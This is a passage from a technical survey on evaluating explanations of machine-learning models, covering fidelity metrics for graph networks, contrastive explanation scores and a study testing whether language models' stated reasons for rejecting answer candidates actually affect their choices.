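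*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes two drawbacks of retraining. Every explanation method needs its own retrained model, which takes a lot of computation. The pattern of deletions can also reveal the class. If a method always deletes the outline of a bird, for example, the retrained model can learn to recognise birds from the shape of the hole. Accuracy then stays high, which makes the deleted pixels look unimportant.

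GInX-Eval adapts the idea to graphs and continues training the existing model, which is called *fine-tuning*, rather than starting again. It has four steps:

1. Rank the links in every graph with the explanation method under test.
2. Delete the top 10% of the ranked links from the training and test graphs.
3. Fine-tune the model on the reduced training graphs and measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
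4. Repeat for 20%, 30% and so on.

The GInX score at each removal level is one minus the accuracy, so a high score means the deleted links were informative. With fine-tuning, deleting irrelevant links first no longer lowered accuracy, which is good evidence that unfamiliar inputs had caused the earlier fall. Gradient-based methods and occlusion had often beaten GNNExplainer on ordinary faithfulness, but they mostly had the lowest GInX scores at the removal level chosen for each dataset. Several explanation methods scored lower than a random choice of links.

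That comparison with random links is a weaker criticism than it seems. On every dataset but one, deleting random links lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the correct ones, so the test can't distinguish a perfect explanation from an arbitrary one on those datasets. Amara and colleagues attribute the similar drops to correlations among links and to the few correct links that a random choice includes.

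GInX-Eval also tests a fine-tuned model instead of the original. Fine-tuning can teach the model to use evidence it did not use before, so the score measures whether the remaining data can support the right label, not whether the original model relied on the deleted links. Amara and colleagues recommend GInX-Eval for validating other metrics and reference explanations, because fine-tuning at every level of deletion takes too much computation for routine use.

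The same change would affect μ. Suppose fine-tuning on graphs without a and b teaches the model that paper c is also a sign of "databases", raising the probability on {c} from 0.30 to 0.70. If nothing else changes, μ for removing a falls from 1.80 to 0.25. This drop comes from what the new model learned about c, so it isn't evidence that the original model relied less on a. The score would also depend on the explanations of all the other papers, because those explanations determine the graphs used for fine-tuning.

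### Fine-tuning on random removals

F-Fidelity avoids the leak by fine-tuning a copy of the model on random deletions, which don't depend on any explanation, so the same copy can be used to score every explanation method. During the test, the evaluator never removes a larger share of the input than was removed in fine-tuning. Suppose that limit is 10% of an image with 1,000 pixels, and an explanation covers 400 pixels. Robust fidelity with a removal rate of 0.5 would delete 200 of them, while F-Fidelity would delete at most 100.

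Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to explanations produced by GradCAM, SmoothGrad Squared and Integrated Gradients, then tested whether each metric could rank the explanations by how much noise they contained. The table shows how well each metric recovered this order by deleting the most important parts of the input. A score of −1 is perfect.

| Data and explanation method | Fidelity | ROAR | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
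|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 images, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet images, GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| SST2 film reviews, Integrated Gradients | −1.00 | not tested | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR almost completely reversed the order for GradCAM on CIFAR-100, so retraining can give worse results than making no correction. F-Fidelity was the only metric with the right sign there, though it was far from perfect. Ordinary fidelity was already perfect on the film reviews, and all four metrics were perfect on the image data when they deleted the least important pixels instead. The off-distribution problem therefore varies with the data and the type of deletion, and evaluators should check for it before applying a remedy.

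*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) also found that lightly adapting the classifier made fidelity scores more stable. However, the adapted copy is a different model, even if its accuracy is similar, so to calculate μ the evaluator would have to run the copy on the full input as well as on the two explanations. If the original model gives the full input 0.90 and the copy gives it 0.80, comparing across the two models produces a ν of −0.08 even though the input has not changed.

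The limit on removals is a bigger obstacle. Liu and colleagues' explanations have at most four nodes, so scoring one can mean deleting nearly all of a large neighbourhood. An evaluator could fine-tune the copy on such extreme deletions, but the copy would then have to learn to classify papers from a few links, which the original model never had to do. The evaluator could instead delete small pieces from the full input, but that brings back the problem of backup evidence.

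### Filling in what is missing

Tables and images need some value in place of whatever the evaluator removes. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three standards for calling a part sufficient:

- **Baseline:** the prediction stays the same when fixed values, such as zeros, replace everything else.
- **Probabilistic:** it stays the same with high probability when the replacements are random draws from a chosen distribution.
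- **Robust:** it stays the same for every possible replacement within a chosen range.

Using a fixed baseline takes little compute, but the resulting inputs may not resemble the model's training data. A mask word is a reasonable choice for a language model trained with the same mask, but a black patch may not resemble anything in an image model's training data. The robust standard suits safety-critical systems, but a single unrealistic replacement can make a part of the input fail it. Checking every replacement is also hard when the model is a neural network.

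The three standards can give the same explanation very different values of ν. Suppose the original probability of refusal is 0.90, and three replacements for an applicant's missing details give 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30. Using the first replacement as a fixed baseline gives a ν of zero, averaging over all three gives −0.62, and taking the worst case gives −1.83. The value of μ would also change unless the counterfactual's ν shifted by the same amount.

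Independent random draws can produce unrealistic combinations of values. An evaluator can avoid these by drawing the missing values to fit the ones the explanation keeps. This leaves the original model unchanged but requires a good model of the data, and the resulting scores can be misleading when features are correlated. Suppose a loan model uses only salary, and the explanation keeps only the applicant's job title. Plausible salaries for that job will be close to the real one, so the prediction barely changes and the job title appears sufficient. For the same reason, removing salary from a larger explanation would give a low μ, even though salary is the only feature the model uses.

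Bassan and colleagues instead train a model to return a sufficient part of the input along with each prediction. They penalise parts that fail to reproduce the prediction or are too large, and they also train the model on partly replaced inputs. This method may suit a developer building a new system, but it can't explain the decisions of a model already in use.

For graphs, an evaluator can alter the messages between nodes and leave the links in place. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) traces this option to GraphMask, a 2021 method. *NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows why the type of alteration matters. Many explanation methods multiply each message by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.5 reduces a message's squared length to a quarter, and the loss accumulates over the layers, so the network's internal values drift out of their normal range even when the explanation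 is correct.

Their alternative mixes each message m with random noise ε of the same length:

altered message = √ρ × m + √(1 − ρ) × ε

The weight ρ is 1 for an intact message and 0 for pure noise. The message's expected squared length is the same for every ρ. The model's parameters don't change, but the evaluator needs access to the model's internal messages, and computing μ would require averaging over many draws.

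Luo and colleagues measured how far the original prediction weakened under each type of alteration, using correct and random explanations.

| Dataset | Alteration | Correct explanation | Random explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count | shrinking messages | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Rings-Count | adding noise | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max | shrinking messages | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Rings-Max | adding noise | 0.14 | 0.13 |

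The smaller losses have been presented as an advantage of noise. For scoring explanations, though, the prediction should weaken more when the explanation is random than when it is correct. On Rings-Max, shrinking the messages separated correct explanations from random ones, but adding noise did not. If the prediction stays about the same regardless of what the explanation contains, both values of ν will be close to zero, and so will μ. Messages with a normal length but a random direction may also be unlike any the network usually computes.

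### Generating realistic counterfactuals

The counterfactual can also be a complete, realistic input. *Diffusion models*, which generate data by reversing a process that gradually adds noise, can produce one. Bechtoldt and Bender (2026), in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, train a diffusion model on graphs labelled with the classifier's own predictions. Their method, GDCE-I, randomises the atoms and bonds of a molecule step by step and records random values from which the model can rebuild the original exactly. It then repeats the reconstruction with the opposite label as the target. An atom or bond changes only if the new target outweighs the recorded random value. The method starts with a little noise and increases the amount until the classifier's prediction changes.

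The table compares GDCE-I with four other methods on Mutagenicity, all using the same classifier. In the last column, the counterfactual had to be a chemically valid molecule and change the prediction of a second, separately trained classifier.

| Method | Changed the prediction | Also valid and confirmed by the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CF² | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| C2Explainer | 68.8% | 0.2% |
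| XPlore | 92.2% | 5.0% |
| D4Explainer | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| GDCE-I | 97.0% | 74.4% |

XPlore changes the prediction nearly as often as GDCE-I, but few of its counterfactuals are possible molecules. XPlore isn't specific to chemistry, and *Beyond Edge Deletion* acknowledges that adding links and changing features only reduces the off-distribution problem. Chemical validity is also a limited check. CF² did fairly well on it despite deleting about 60% of the bonds on average, because small fragments can still obey the rules of chemical bonding.

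The second classifier is meant to catch counterfactuals that exploit a quirk of the first. Bechtoldt and Bender count its agreement as evidence of faithfulness, which is questionable; agreement is better evidence that the counterfactual reflects a pattern in the data. If the original model relies on a quirk, a counterfactual that exposes the quirk is faithful to that model, but a second model without the quirk will disagree.

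GDCE-I leaves the tested model unchanged, but it needs a new diffusion model for every dataset. Pushing the generator harder toward the target label also made its counterfactuals less realistic. The share of changed predictions rose from 74.0% to 99.8%, but the share of those counterfactuals that were valid molecules fell from 85.2% to 77.6%. Bechtoldt and Bender expect no benefit on artificial graphs, where the data put few constraints on what counts as realistic.

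A realistic counterfactual usually replaces evidence instead of just removing it. In one of Bechtoldt and Bender's examples, GDCE-I replaces a nitro group with a group made of sulphur and oxygen, and the model no longer predicts that the molecule is mutagenic. The new group may itself be evidence against mutagenicity. Suppose the model's original probability of mutagenicity is 0.90, deleting a group lowers it to 0.60, and replacing that group lowers it to 0.30. If the full molecule is the factual explanation and each change counts as one edit, μ is 0.54 for the deletion and 1.83 for the replacement. The replacement's higher score combines the loss of the old group with the effect of the new one.

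Using the full molecule as the factual explanation also means that the factual half of the score tests nothing. If the evaluator keeps a small factual explanation, such as the two bonds of the nitro group, the model still has to classify a fragment, even when the counterfactual is realistic.

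## Measuring contrast with a specific alternative

Counterfactual relevance measures how far a prediction moves from the original, but not which class it moves towards. Suppose a GNN classifies a paper by topic and gives databases a probability of 0.60, machine learning 0.30 and robotics 0.10. A reader asks why the model chose databases rather than machine learning. The evaluator uses the full input as the factual explanation, so its ν is zero, and tries separately removing each of two linked papers, one about web search and the other about SQL, a language for querying databases.

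| Removed paper | Databases | Machine learning | Robotics | μ | Fall in the log-odds of databases over machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| web search | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| SQL | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 1.39 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. Removing the SQL paper lowers them from ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69 to −0.69.

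The web search paper has twice the μ of the SQL paper, but the SQL paper explains much better why the model did not choose the foil, machine learning. Without the SQL paper, the model chooses machine learning. Without the web search paper, it chooses robotics, and the probability of machine learning falls. Robotics alone contributes (0.10 − 0.50) × ln(0.10/0.50) = 0.64 of the web search paper's μ of 0.89, although the reader did not ask about robotics.

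With only two classes, there is only one possible foil. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) similarly notes that contrastive and counterfactual explanations differ when there are several classes, but that the distinction is less clear when there are two.

### What a contrastive question asks

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Such a question has a topic, which is the fact to explain; a contrast class, which contains the topic and its alternatives; and a standard for deciding which reasons are relevant. In the example, the topic is the choice of databases, and the contrast class contains databases and machine learning. Adding robotics to the contrast class produces a different question, even if the reader still asks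 "why databases?"

In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton proposes a difference condition, which requires a good answer to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If Johnson took steroids, this can explain why he, rather than a rival who took none, won a race, but not why he won rather than a rival who also took them.

Lipton argues that explaining why Johnson won, and adding that only one runner could win, is not enough to explain why he beat a particular rival. If it were, an explanation of why Johnson beat one rival would also explain why he beat every other. μ has the same defect because it gives a removal the same score whichever foil the reader names.

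He also rejects David Lewis's proposal to cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford, and his invitation from Monash meets this requirement. But it would still meet it if Oxford had invited him too, and then the invitation would not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

Evidence that supports the fact and the foil equally therefore cannot explain the contrast. Suppose the paper also links to one on data mining, and removing that link changes the probabilities to 0.30 for databases, 0.15 for machine learning and 0.55 for robotics. Databases is still twice as probable as machine learning, so the log-odds between them don't change. Yet μ is 1.08, higher than for either of the other two papers.

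Lipton's difference condition works best with two actual cases, such as two runners, but a classifier has one input and a label it didn't predict. An evaluator can create a second case by running the model on altered inputs. Lipton also doesn't say how to weigh differences that favor opposite outcomes, but the log-odds combine conflicting evidence into a net result.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* brought these ideas to AI and warns that people often leave the foil unstated, so someone has to infer it. It also warns that two complete explanations, one for each outcome, do not make a contrastive explanation. A reader given separate lists of the evidence for databases and for machine learning still has to find the difference. However, *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that a contrastive answer can be complete without listing, or even knowing, every cause.

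Philosophers disagree about whether all scientific explanations are contrastive. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, considers the dispute merely linguistic. However it ends, a reader who names a foil needs a score that takes the foil into account.

The philosopher Elliott Sober proposes that a hypothesis cannot explain why one thing is true rather than another unless it makes the first more probable than the second. By analogy, a factual explanation should at least make the fact more probable than the foil. An explanation on which the model assigns a probability of 0.35 to databases (the fact) and 0.45 to machine learning (the foil) would not meet this requirement.

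### Scores that name the foil

The simplest such score is targeted validity, which requires that f(x′) = foil for the counterfactual x′. Untargeted validity requires only that f(x′) ≠ f(x).

DFKI, the German research centre that produced the review, lists both versions in its online VXAI catalogue. Most authors report the share of counterfactuals that pass.

In the example, removing any of the three papers changes the label, so all three removals pass the untargeted test, but only the removal of the SQL paper passes the targeted test.

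A yes-or-no test doesn't count near misses, so some authors report the model's probability for the requested class, or the distance between the predicted and target probabilities. But the requested class's probability can rise even when the contrast doesn't change. If a removal eliminates only evidence for robotics, the probabilities of databases, machine learning and robotics might become 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01. Machine learning has gained three percentage points, but databases is still twice as probable.

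In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) use a score with the same structure as μ. They alter only the features that an explanation method selects, then divide the share of changed labels by the average distance between the original and altered inputs. A softer version replaces the share of changed labels with the average fall in the original label's probability. They designed this version for two classes and warn that it may not fully capture what happens with more. In the example, the softer version gives all three removals 0.30, because the probability of databases falls from 0.60 to 0.30 each time.

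Replacing ν with log-odds turns μ into a score for a specific foil:

contrast = ( λ(factual) − λ(counterfactual) ) / (number of elements removed), where λ = ln( p(fact) / p(foil) )

This gives 0.29 for the web search paper, 1.39 for the SQL paper and zero for the data mining paper. A negative score means the removal favours the fact over the foil. The new score still has some of μ's weaknesses, since the subtraction can hide a poor factual explanation and another paper may make up for the removed one.

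It also needs a check on whether the foil is a plausible prediction. Suppose another removal gives databases a probability of 0.001, machine learning 0.010 and robotics 0.989. The log-odds fall by 3.00, more than twice as much as for the SQL paper, but the model now predicts robotics, and the foil's probability is only 0.010. Reporting the foil's probability or targeted validity alongside the score would show this.

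### Contrastive erasure and gradients

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) apply this idea to language models, which choose each *token* (a word or part of a word) from tens of thousands of options. After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually highlight the last word, "from", because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But "from" supports "crying" and "walking" just as well. A contrastive explanation highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

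Their contrastive erasure score deletes token i from the input x and compares the effects on the two outputs:

[ q(fact | x) − q(fact | x without i) ] − [ q(foil | x) − q(foil | x without i) ]

Here q is the model's output for a token. If q is a log-probability, or the raw score that the model converts into a probability, the result equals the fall in the log-odds. With plain probabilities, the data mining paper would score (0.60 − 0.30) − (0.30 − 0.15) = 0.15, although it doesn't favour databases over machine learning.

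Erasure requires a separate run of the model for every token. Gradient methods approximate its results with less computation by calculating how q(fact) − q(foil) responds to slight changes in each token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it. Contrastive gradient norm adds up the absolute values of these responses, so it measures the size of a token's influence but not whether the token favors the fact or the foil. Contrastive gradient × input multiplies each response by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products, so its sign also shows which one the token favors.

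Yin and Neubig tested these methods on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good explanation should rank "teenagers" first. The score is one divided by the rank of the first correct token, averaged over sentences, so 1 is perfect. The table shows some results for GPT-2.

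| Evidence and prediction | Average distance in tokens | Gradient × input, ordinary | Gradient × input, contrastive | Erasure, ordinary | Erasure, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "teenagers", then "themselves" | 2.90 | 0.497 | 0.860 | 0.728 | 0.951 |
| "sketch" (of lights), then "doesn't" | 3.94 | 0.369 | 0.631 | 0.434 | 0.502 |
| "Jeffrey", then "hasn't" | 1.13 | 0.944 | 0.889 | 0.718 | 0.836 |
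| "this", then "mouse" | 1.00 | 0.984 | 0.507 | 0.628 | 0.352 |

Across 11 grammatical patterns and three attribution methods, naming the foil improved 23 of the 33 results for GPT-2. In each of the ten cases where it made the result worse, the evidence was an average of at most 1.13 tokens before the prediction. Ordinary methods tend to highlight the last token, so they may have highlighted the right word in these cases only because of its position. The test also depends on the assumption that GPT-2 uses the word a grammarian would point to, so it is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

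Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted, and collected 4,000 answers. Accuracy was 61.4% without an explanation. Making the explanations contrastive raised accuracy only slightly, from 64.0% to 65.6% for gradient × input and from 63.1% to 64.6% for erasure.

Later studies adopted these methods. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) compares them with its own contrastive methods on GPT-2 Small. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses six attribution methods contrastively and describes the general approach as subtracting the foil's score from the target's. With gradient norm, however, the subtraction has to come before taking the norm. If the gradients for the target and foil are equally large but point in opposite directions, subtracting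 their norms gives zero, even though the input token strongly affects the choice between them.

### Keeping only what separates two classes

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, isolate the contrast inside the model. A neural classifier turns the input into a list of numbers, h, and its last layer computes each class's raw score by multiplying h by that class's weights, w. The difference between the scores for the fact and the foil is therefore u · h, where u = w(fact) − w(foil). Only the part of h that lies along u affects the choice between the two classes. The method keeps that part and discards the rest:

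projection of h = ( u · h / u · u ) × u

Jacovi and colleagues then remove a feature and measure how much the fact loses to the foil, ignoring all other classes. With p for the probabilities before the removal and q for those after it, the score is

δ = p(fact) / ( p(fact) + p(foil) ) − q(fact) / ( q(fact) + q(foil) )

For the SQL paper, δ is 0.667 − 0.333 = 0.33. It is 0.07 for the web search paper and zero for the data mining paper. Unlike μ, δ can't become arbitrarily large, because it always lies between −1 and 1.

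The projection leaves u · h unchanged, so δ is the same with or without it. An evaluator can therefore calculate δ from the model's output probabilities without access to h. To measure the effect of the projection, Jacovi and colleagues instead used the symmetric KL divergence, the same quantity as in ν, which they describe as a measure of global change in the model's behaviour.

They tested δ by planting a cue in MultiNLI, a dataset where a model decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In one version, the second sentence began with "Indeed," in every entailment example and with "Though," in all others. The planted word distinguishes entailment from the other two classes but can't help the model choose between contradiction and neutral. Models trained on this data were over 97% accurate, so they very probably used the cue.

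For a random sample of 1,000 examples, they masked each word of the second sentence in turn and ranked the words by δ. The word planted as a cue for entailment should have ranked first if entailment was the fact or the foil, and not otherwise. The rankings matched this expectation in 98.45% of cases. For cues planted for contradiction and neutral, the figures were 96.9% and 96.1%. When the model predicted neutral, masking the cue for entailment produced an average δ of 0.101 with entailment as the foil, but only 0.002 with contradiction as the foil. A score that ignored the foil would have been the same in both cases.

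This is better evidence than agreement with human expectations, because the experimenters knew which contrast the cue could help with. But a single word that perfectly identifies a class is easy to detect, and cues in real data are usually weaker and more redundant.

### Pertinent positives and negatives

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that gives two explanations for each decision. A *pertinent positive* is a minimal set of features that is enough for the original label, and a *pertinent negative* is a minimal set of absent features that would change the label if added. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. For a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative can be a short line at the top that would turn it into a 5.

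The pertinent positive is a factual explanation, and adding the pertinent negative to the full input produces a counterfactual. μ doesn't suit this pair, because the two inputs differ not only by the pertinent negative but also by everything the pertinent positive leaves out. An evaluator could instead compare the counterfactual with the full input and check the pertinent positive separately.

To find a pertinent negative, the search minimises a penalty calculated on the altered input:

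max( score of the original class − highest score of any other class, −κ )

The constant κ sets how far ahead another class has to be before the penalty stops falling. The search also penalises large changes and, where possible, unrealistic ones. It accepts any other class, so it ends at whichever is easiest to reach. To explain the decision relative to a specific foil, the penalty would have to use the foil's score instead of the highest score among the other classes.

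In one experiment, a neural network sorted a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk. It rated one invoice medium because the supplier was registered with the company but the goods were of a risky type. The invoice's pertinent negative was the supplier's absence from lists of forbidden parties, since being on one would make the invoice high risk. Dhurandhar and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the method identified high risk as closer than low risk. But it doesn't explain why the invoice is medium rather than low risk, which a supplier may want to know.

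Experts judged the explanations for 45 invoices, 15 from each risk level. They accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. For two older methods, they accepted 88.2% (LRP) and 86.6% (LIME) of the features ranked as positive evidence. The gap between the pertinent positives and LRP is about one invoice.

On all three datasets in the paper, every pertinent positive kept the original label and every pertinent negative changed it, but the method searches for these outcomes.

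### Who chooses the foil

An evaluator can automatically use the runner-up, here machine learning, as the foil. Other foils give different rankings. The table shows the fall in the log-odds of databases over each foil, along with two ways of averaging.

| Foil | Web search paper | SQL paper | Data mining paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| machine learning | 0.29 | **1.39** | 0 |
| robotics | 2.30 | 0.69 | **2.40** |
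| equal average of both | **1.30** | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| average weighted by the foils' original probabilities | 0.79 | **1.21** | 0.60 |

Each paper comes first for at least one choice. The equal average puts the web search paper ahead of the SQL paper, just as μ does, because it counts robotics as much as machine learning even though robotics had a low original probability. Weighting the foils by their original probabilities reduces this problem, but the result still combines answers to two questions.

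Even "the runner-up" could mean either the second most probable class on the original input or the strongest competitor after the removal. The penalties in CF² use the latter, so the foil can change during the search. Here, the strongest competitor would be robotics for the web search and data mining papers but machine learning for the SQL paper, so the evaluator would be comparing contrasts with different foils.

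Averaging over foils can also hide an important problem. Jacovi and colleagues studied a model that assigns short biographies to 27 professions, and masked the names and pronouns. For biographies that the model labelled "paralegal", δ was 10.5 percentage points with attorney as the foil, 1.2 with accountant and 0.02 with composer. The model used demographic clues mainly to tell paralegals from attorneys. In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men. An equally weighted average over all 26 foils would be at most 0.8 percentage points, based on the three largest values they report.

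The sign of the effect can also change with the alternative. For biographies labelled "physician", names and pronouns favoured physician over professor by 0.6 percentage points but favoured nurse over physician by 0.3 points. Averaging these effects would partly cancel them, even though both show that the model uses demographic clues.

A developer investigating an error can use the correct label as the foil. In one biography of a medical student, the model predicted physician instead of the correct label, surgeon. Without a specific foil, the most influential phrase was "top medicine", which fits both professions. With surgeon as the foil, the most influential phrase was "patients died".

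Someone affected by a decision should usually choose the foil, because only that person knows what they expected. But people often just ask "why?", and *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) notes that this leaves a vast number of possible foils. One solution is to predict the foil. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* argues that the predicted foil should represent the decision-maker's own reasoning, so that the explanation addresses the gap in that reasoning. If the prediction is wrong, even a good explanation will answer a different question from the one the person asked, so the explanation should state its foil.

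A language model has tens of thousands of possible foils, too many to inspect one by one. Yin and Neubig generated explanations for frequent words against 10,000 foils, using 500 sentences for each word, and grouped the foils whose explanations were similar. When the predicted word was "he", female pronouns such as "she", "her" and "herself" formed one group. An evaluator could report a score for each group to show differences that would be lost in an overall average.

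## Testing a language model's stated reasons for rejecting an alternative

A language model can also write its own explanation and name the foil in it. After choosing one candidate from a list, it might write, "I ruled out B because its profile gives no date of death." An attribution method derives its explanation from the model's gradients or its outputs on altered inputs, but the model generates a written explanation like any other text. The stated reason may therefore only be what a person would plausibly say, rather than what led to the choice.

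A model's stated reason for rejecting an alternative may contain words that don't appear in the input, so an evaluator can't simply keep or delete what it mentions. If the stated reason for rejecting option B is a missing date, the evaluator can instead add a date to B's profile. If the missing date mattered, the model should become more likely to choose B. This test needs controls because the model may still reject B for other faults, or switch to B merely because its profile is now longer.

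### Supplying the missing fact

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this test on 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts about people or films. The model received a question and a short profile of each candidate, then chose a candidate. It then named a candidate it had ruled out and said what that candidate's profile lacked. In a pilot with three models and 40 questions, the models gave such a reason in 20.8% of cases unprompted and in 72.5% when asked. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact that the model said was missing.

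In one case, Llama-3.1-8B chose the film *Nootrukku Nooru* and ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi asked again under five conditions.

| Condition | Added sentence | Edited profile | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | none | none | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| R1 | the director died in 2010 | *The Hole in the Wall* | *The Hole in the Wall* |
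| R2 | an irrelevant fact about a Chilean league season | *The Hole in the Wall* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| R3 | the director died in 2010 | *The Subterraneans*, which the model hadn't mentioned | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| R4 | an irrelevant fact about a Chilean league season | *The Subterraneans* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

The model changed its choice only when the missing fact was added to the rejected film's profile. Rastogi had taken the sentence from another candidate's profile and replaced the subject, so it is false of this film. The test is still valid, because the model's only stated objection was that the profile omitted the fact. But the new answer can't be right, because the question compared *Nootrukku Nooru* with a different film, *The Hole*, so a stated reason can influence a choice without being a good reason.

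Comparing R1 with R2, or R3 with R4, isolates the effect of the sentence's content, while comparing R1 with R3, or R2 with R4, isolates the effect of its location. The main run had three parts.

| Part | Models | Candidates per question | Items tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | 4 | 387 of 1,204 |
| B | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-14B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4 | 314 of 875 |
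| C | the same as in Part A | 6 | 563 of 1,293 |

Rastogi left out items where the rejected candidate was the correct answer. Eight automatic checks removed other items, such as those where the named fact was already in the profile. All six models are small by current standards, and four are Qwen models or derived from them, so the experiment covers only about three independent designs.

The models used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that tests of written explanations often treat a single run as definitive, although a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Greedy decoding avoids this problem, and R0 reproduced the original choice in all 1,264 items. However, the results may not hold for sampled answers.

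### The effects of content and location

For each comparison, Rastogi counted the items where only one of the two edits made the model choose the edited candidate. The odds ratio is the number of these items where the first edit worked divided by the number where the second did. The p-values in the table include Holm's correction, which makes the threshold stricter because there are twelve tests.

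| Comparison | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the rejected candidate (R1, R2) | **3.57 (p = 0.021)** | 1.67 (p = 1.00) | 2.13 (p = 0.149) |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned candidate (R3, R4) | 2.83 (p = 0.243) | 3.25 (p = 0.245) | **4.40 (p = 0.017)** |
| Missing fact, at the rejected or unmentioned candidate (R1, R3) | 1.89 (p = 0.243) | 0.83 (p = 1.00) | **2.04 (p = 0.035)** |
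| Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected or unmentioned candidate (R2, R4) | 2.11 (p = 0.349) | 1.22 (p = 1.00) | **4.00 (p = 0.0008)** |

In Part A, adding the missing fact to the rejected candidate had more effect than adding the irrelevant sentence in 25 items and less effect in 7. This result held when any one model was excluded. But the two sentences had the same effect in more than 90% of the roughly 380 items, so the net difference was only about five percentage points.

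Rastogi designed the study to detect a different contrast, the effect of the missing fact at the unmentioned candidate in Part A. If a model really requires a date of death, supplying one should help any candidate that lacks it. The results favored the missing fact 17 to 6, which is significant alone (p = 0.035) but not after correction (p = 0.243). The same comparison passed in Part C, but only because of Mistral, without which the uncorrected p-value is 0.30. No part of the study established an effect of content at both locations.

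The strongest result is in Part C, where the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when it appeared in the rejected candidate's profile than in the unmentioned candidate's, by 36 items to 9. A test that edited only the rejected profile, without an irrelevant sentence as a control, would count such switches as evidence for the explanation.

The rejected candidate is often the runner-up, so a smaller change in probability may be enough to make it the model's top choice. In Part C, its average probability before any edit was 0.140, compared with 0.060 for the unmentioned candidate. To test whether this gap explained the difference in results, Rastogi selected 87 items where the two probabilities were within a factor of three. The difference remained, at 8 items to 1, but 85 of the 87 items came from Llama, so the test doesn't establish whether the same is true of the other models.

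The content effect also has other possible explanations. The missing fact came from another profile in the same question, while the irrelevant sentence almost always came from elsewhere in the dataset, so the two differed in fluency and in how often they mentioned another candidate (28.0% and 4.3%, respectively). Excluding items with such mentions strengthened the Part A result, but in the third of items where the sentences were closest in fluency, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. An added date can also change which answer the question favours, and Rastogi couldn't rule this out for most questions about film directors. The experiment is modest evidence that stated reasons sometimes matter, but it doesn't show that the stated reason caused the original choice.

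### Written choices and token probabilities

Rastogi also made the models answer with a single letter and recorded the probability of each option. In the Llama example, the probability of *The Hole in the Wall* was 0.055 originally, 0.079 with the missing fact and 0.089 with the irrelevant sentence. The irrelevant sentence raised the probability more, although only the missing fact changed the written choice.

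Written choices and probabilities pointed in the same direction in all six content comparisons but in opposite directions in four of the six location comparisons. In Part C, the irrelevant sentence changed more written choices at the rejected candidate than at the unmentioned one, but its average effect on probability was 2.6 percentage points lower at the rejected candidate.

Rastogi tested three possible reasons for the disagreement, but its cause remains unknown. A candidate with a high probability has less room to rise, but adjusting for this widened the gap. Measuring each candidate's lead over its strongest competitor didn't remove the disagreement. The disagreement also wasn't due to a few large falls in probability outweighing many small rises, because falls were also more common than rises.

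The probability measure also failed to give complete results for two of the six models. For one, it worked on 55.4% of the responses with four candidates and 32.8% with six. For the other, the DeepSeek model, it failed on all 425 responses because the first token was never an option letter. That model always starts by writing out its reasoning. Many current models do the same, so evaluators would have to change the measure to use it on them.

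### A parsing error that would have changed the results

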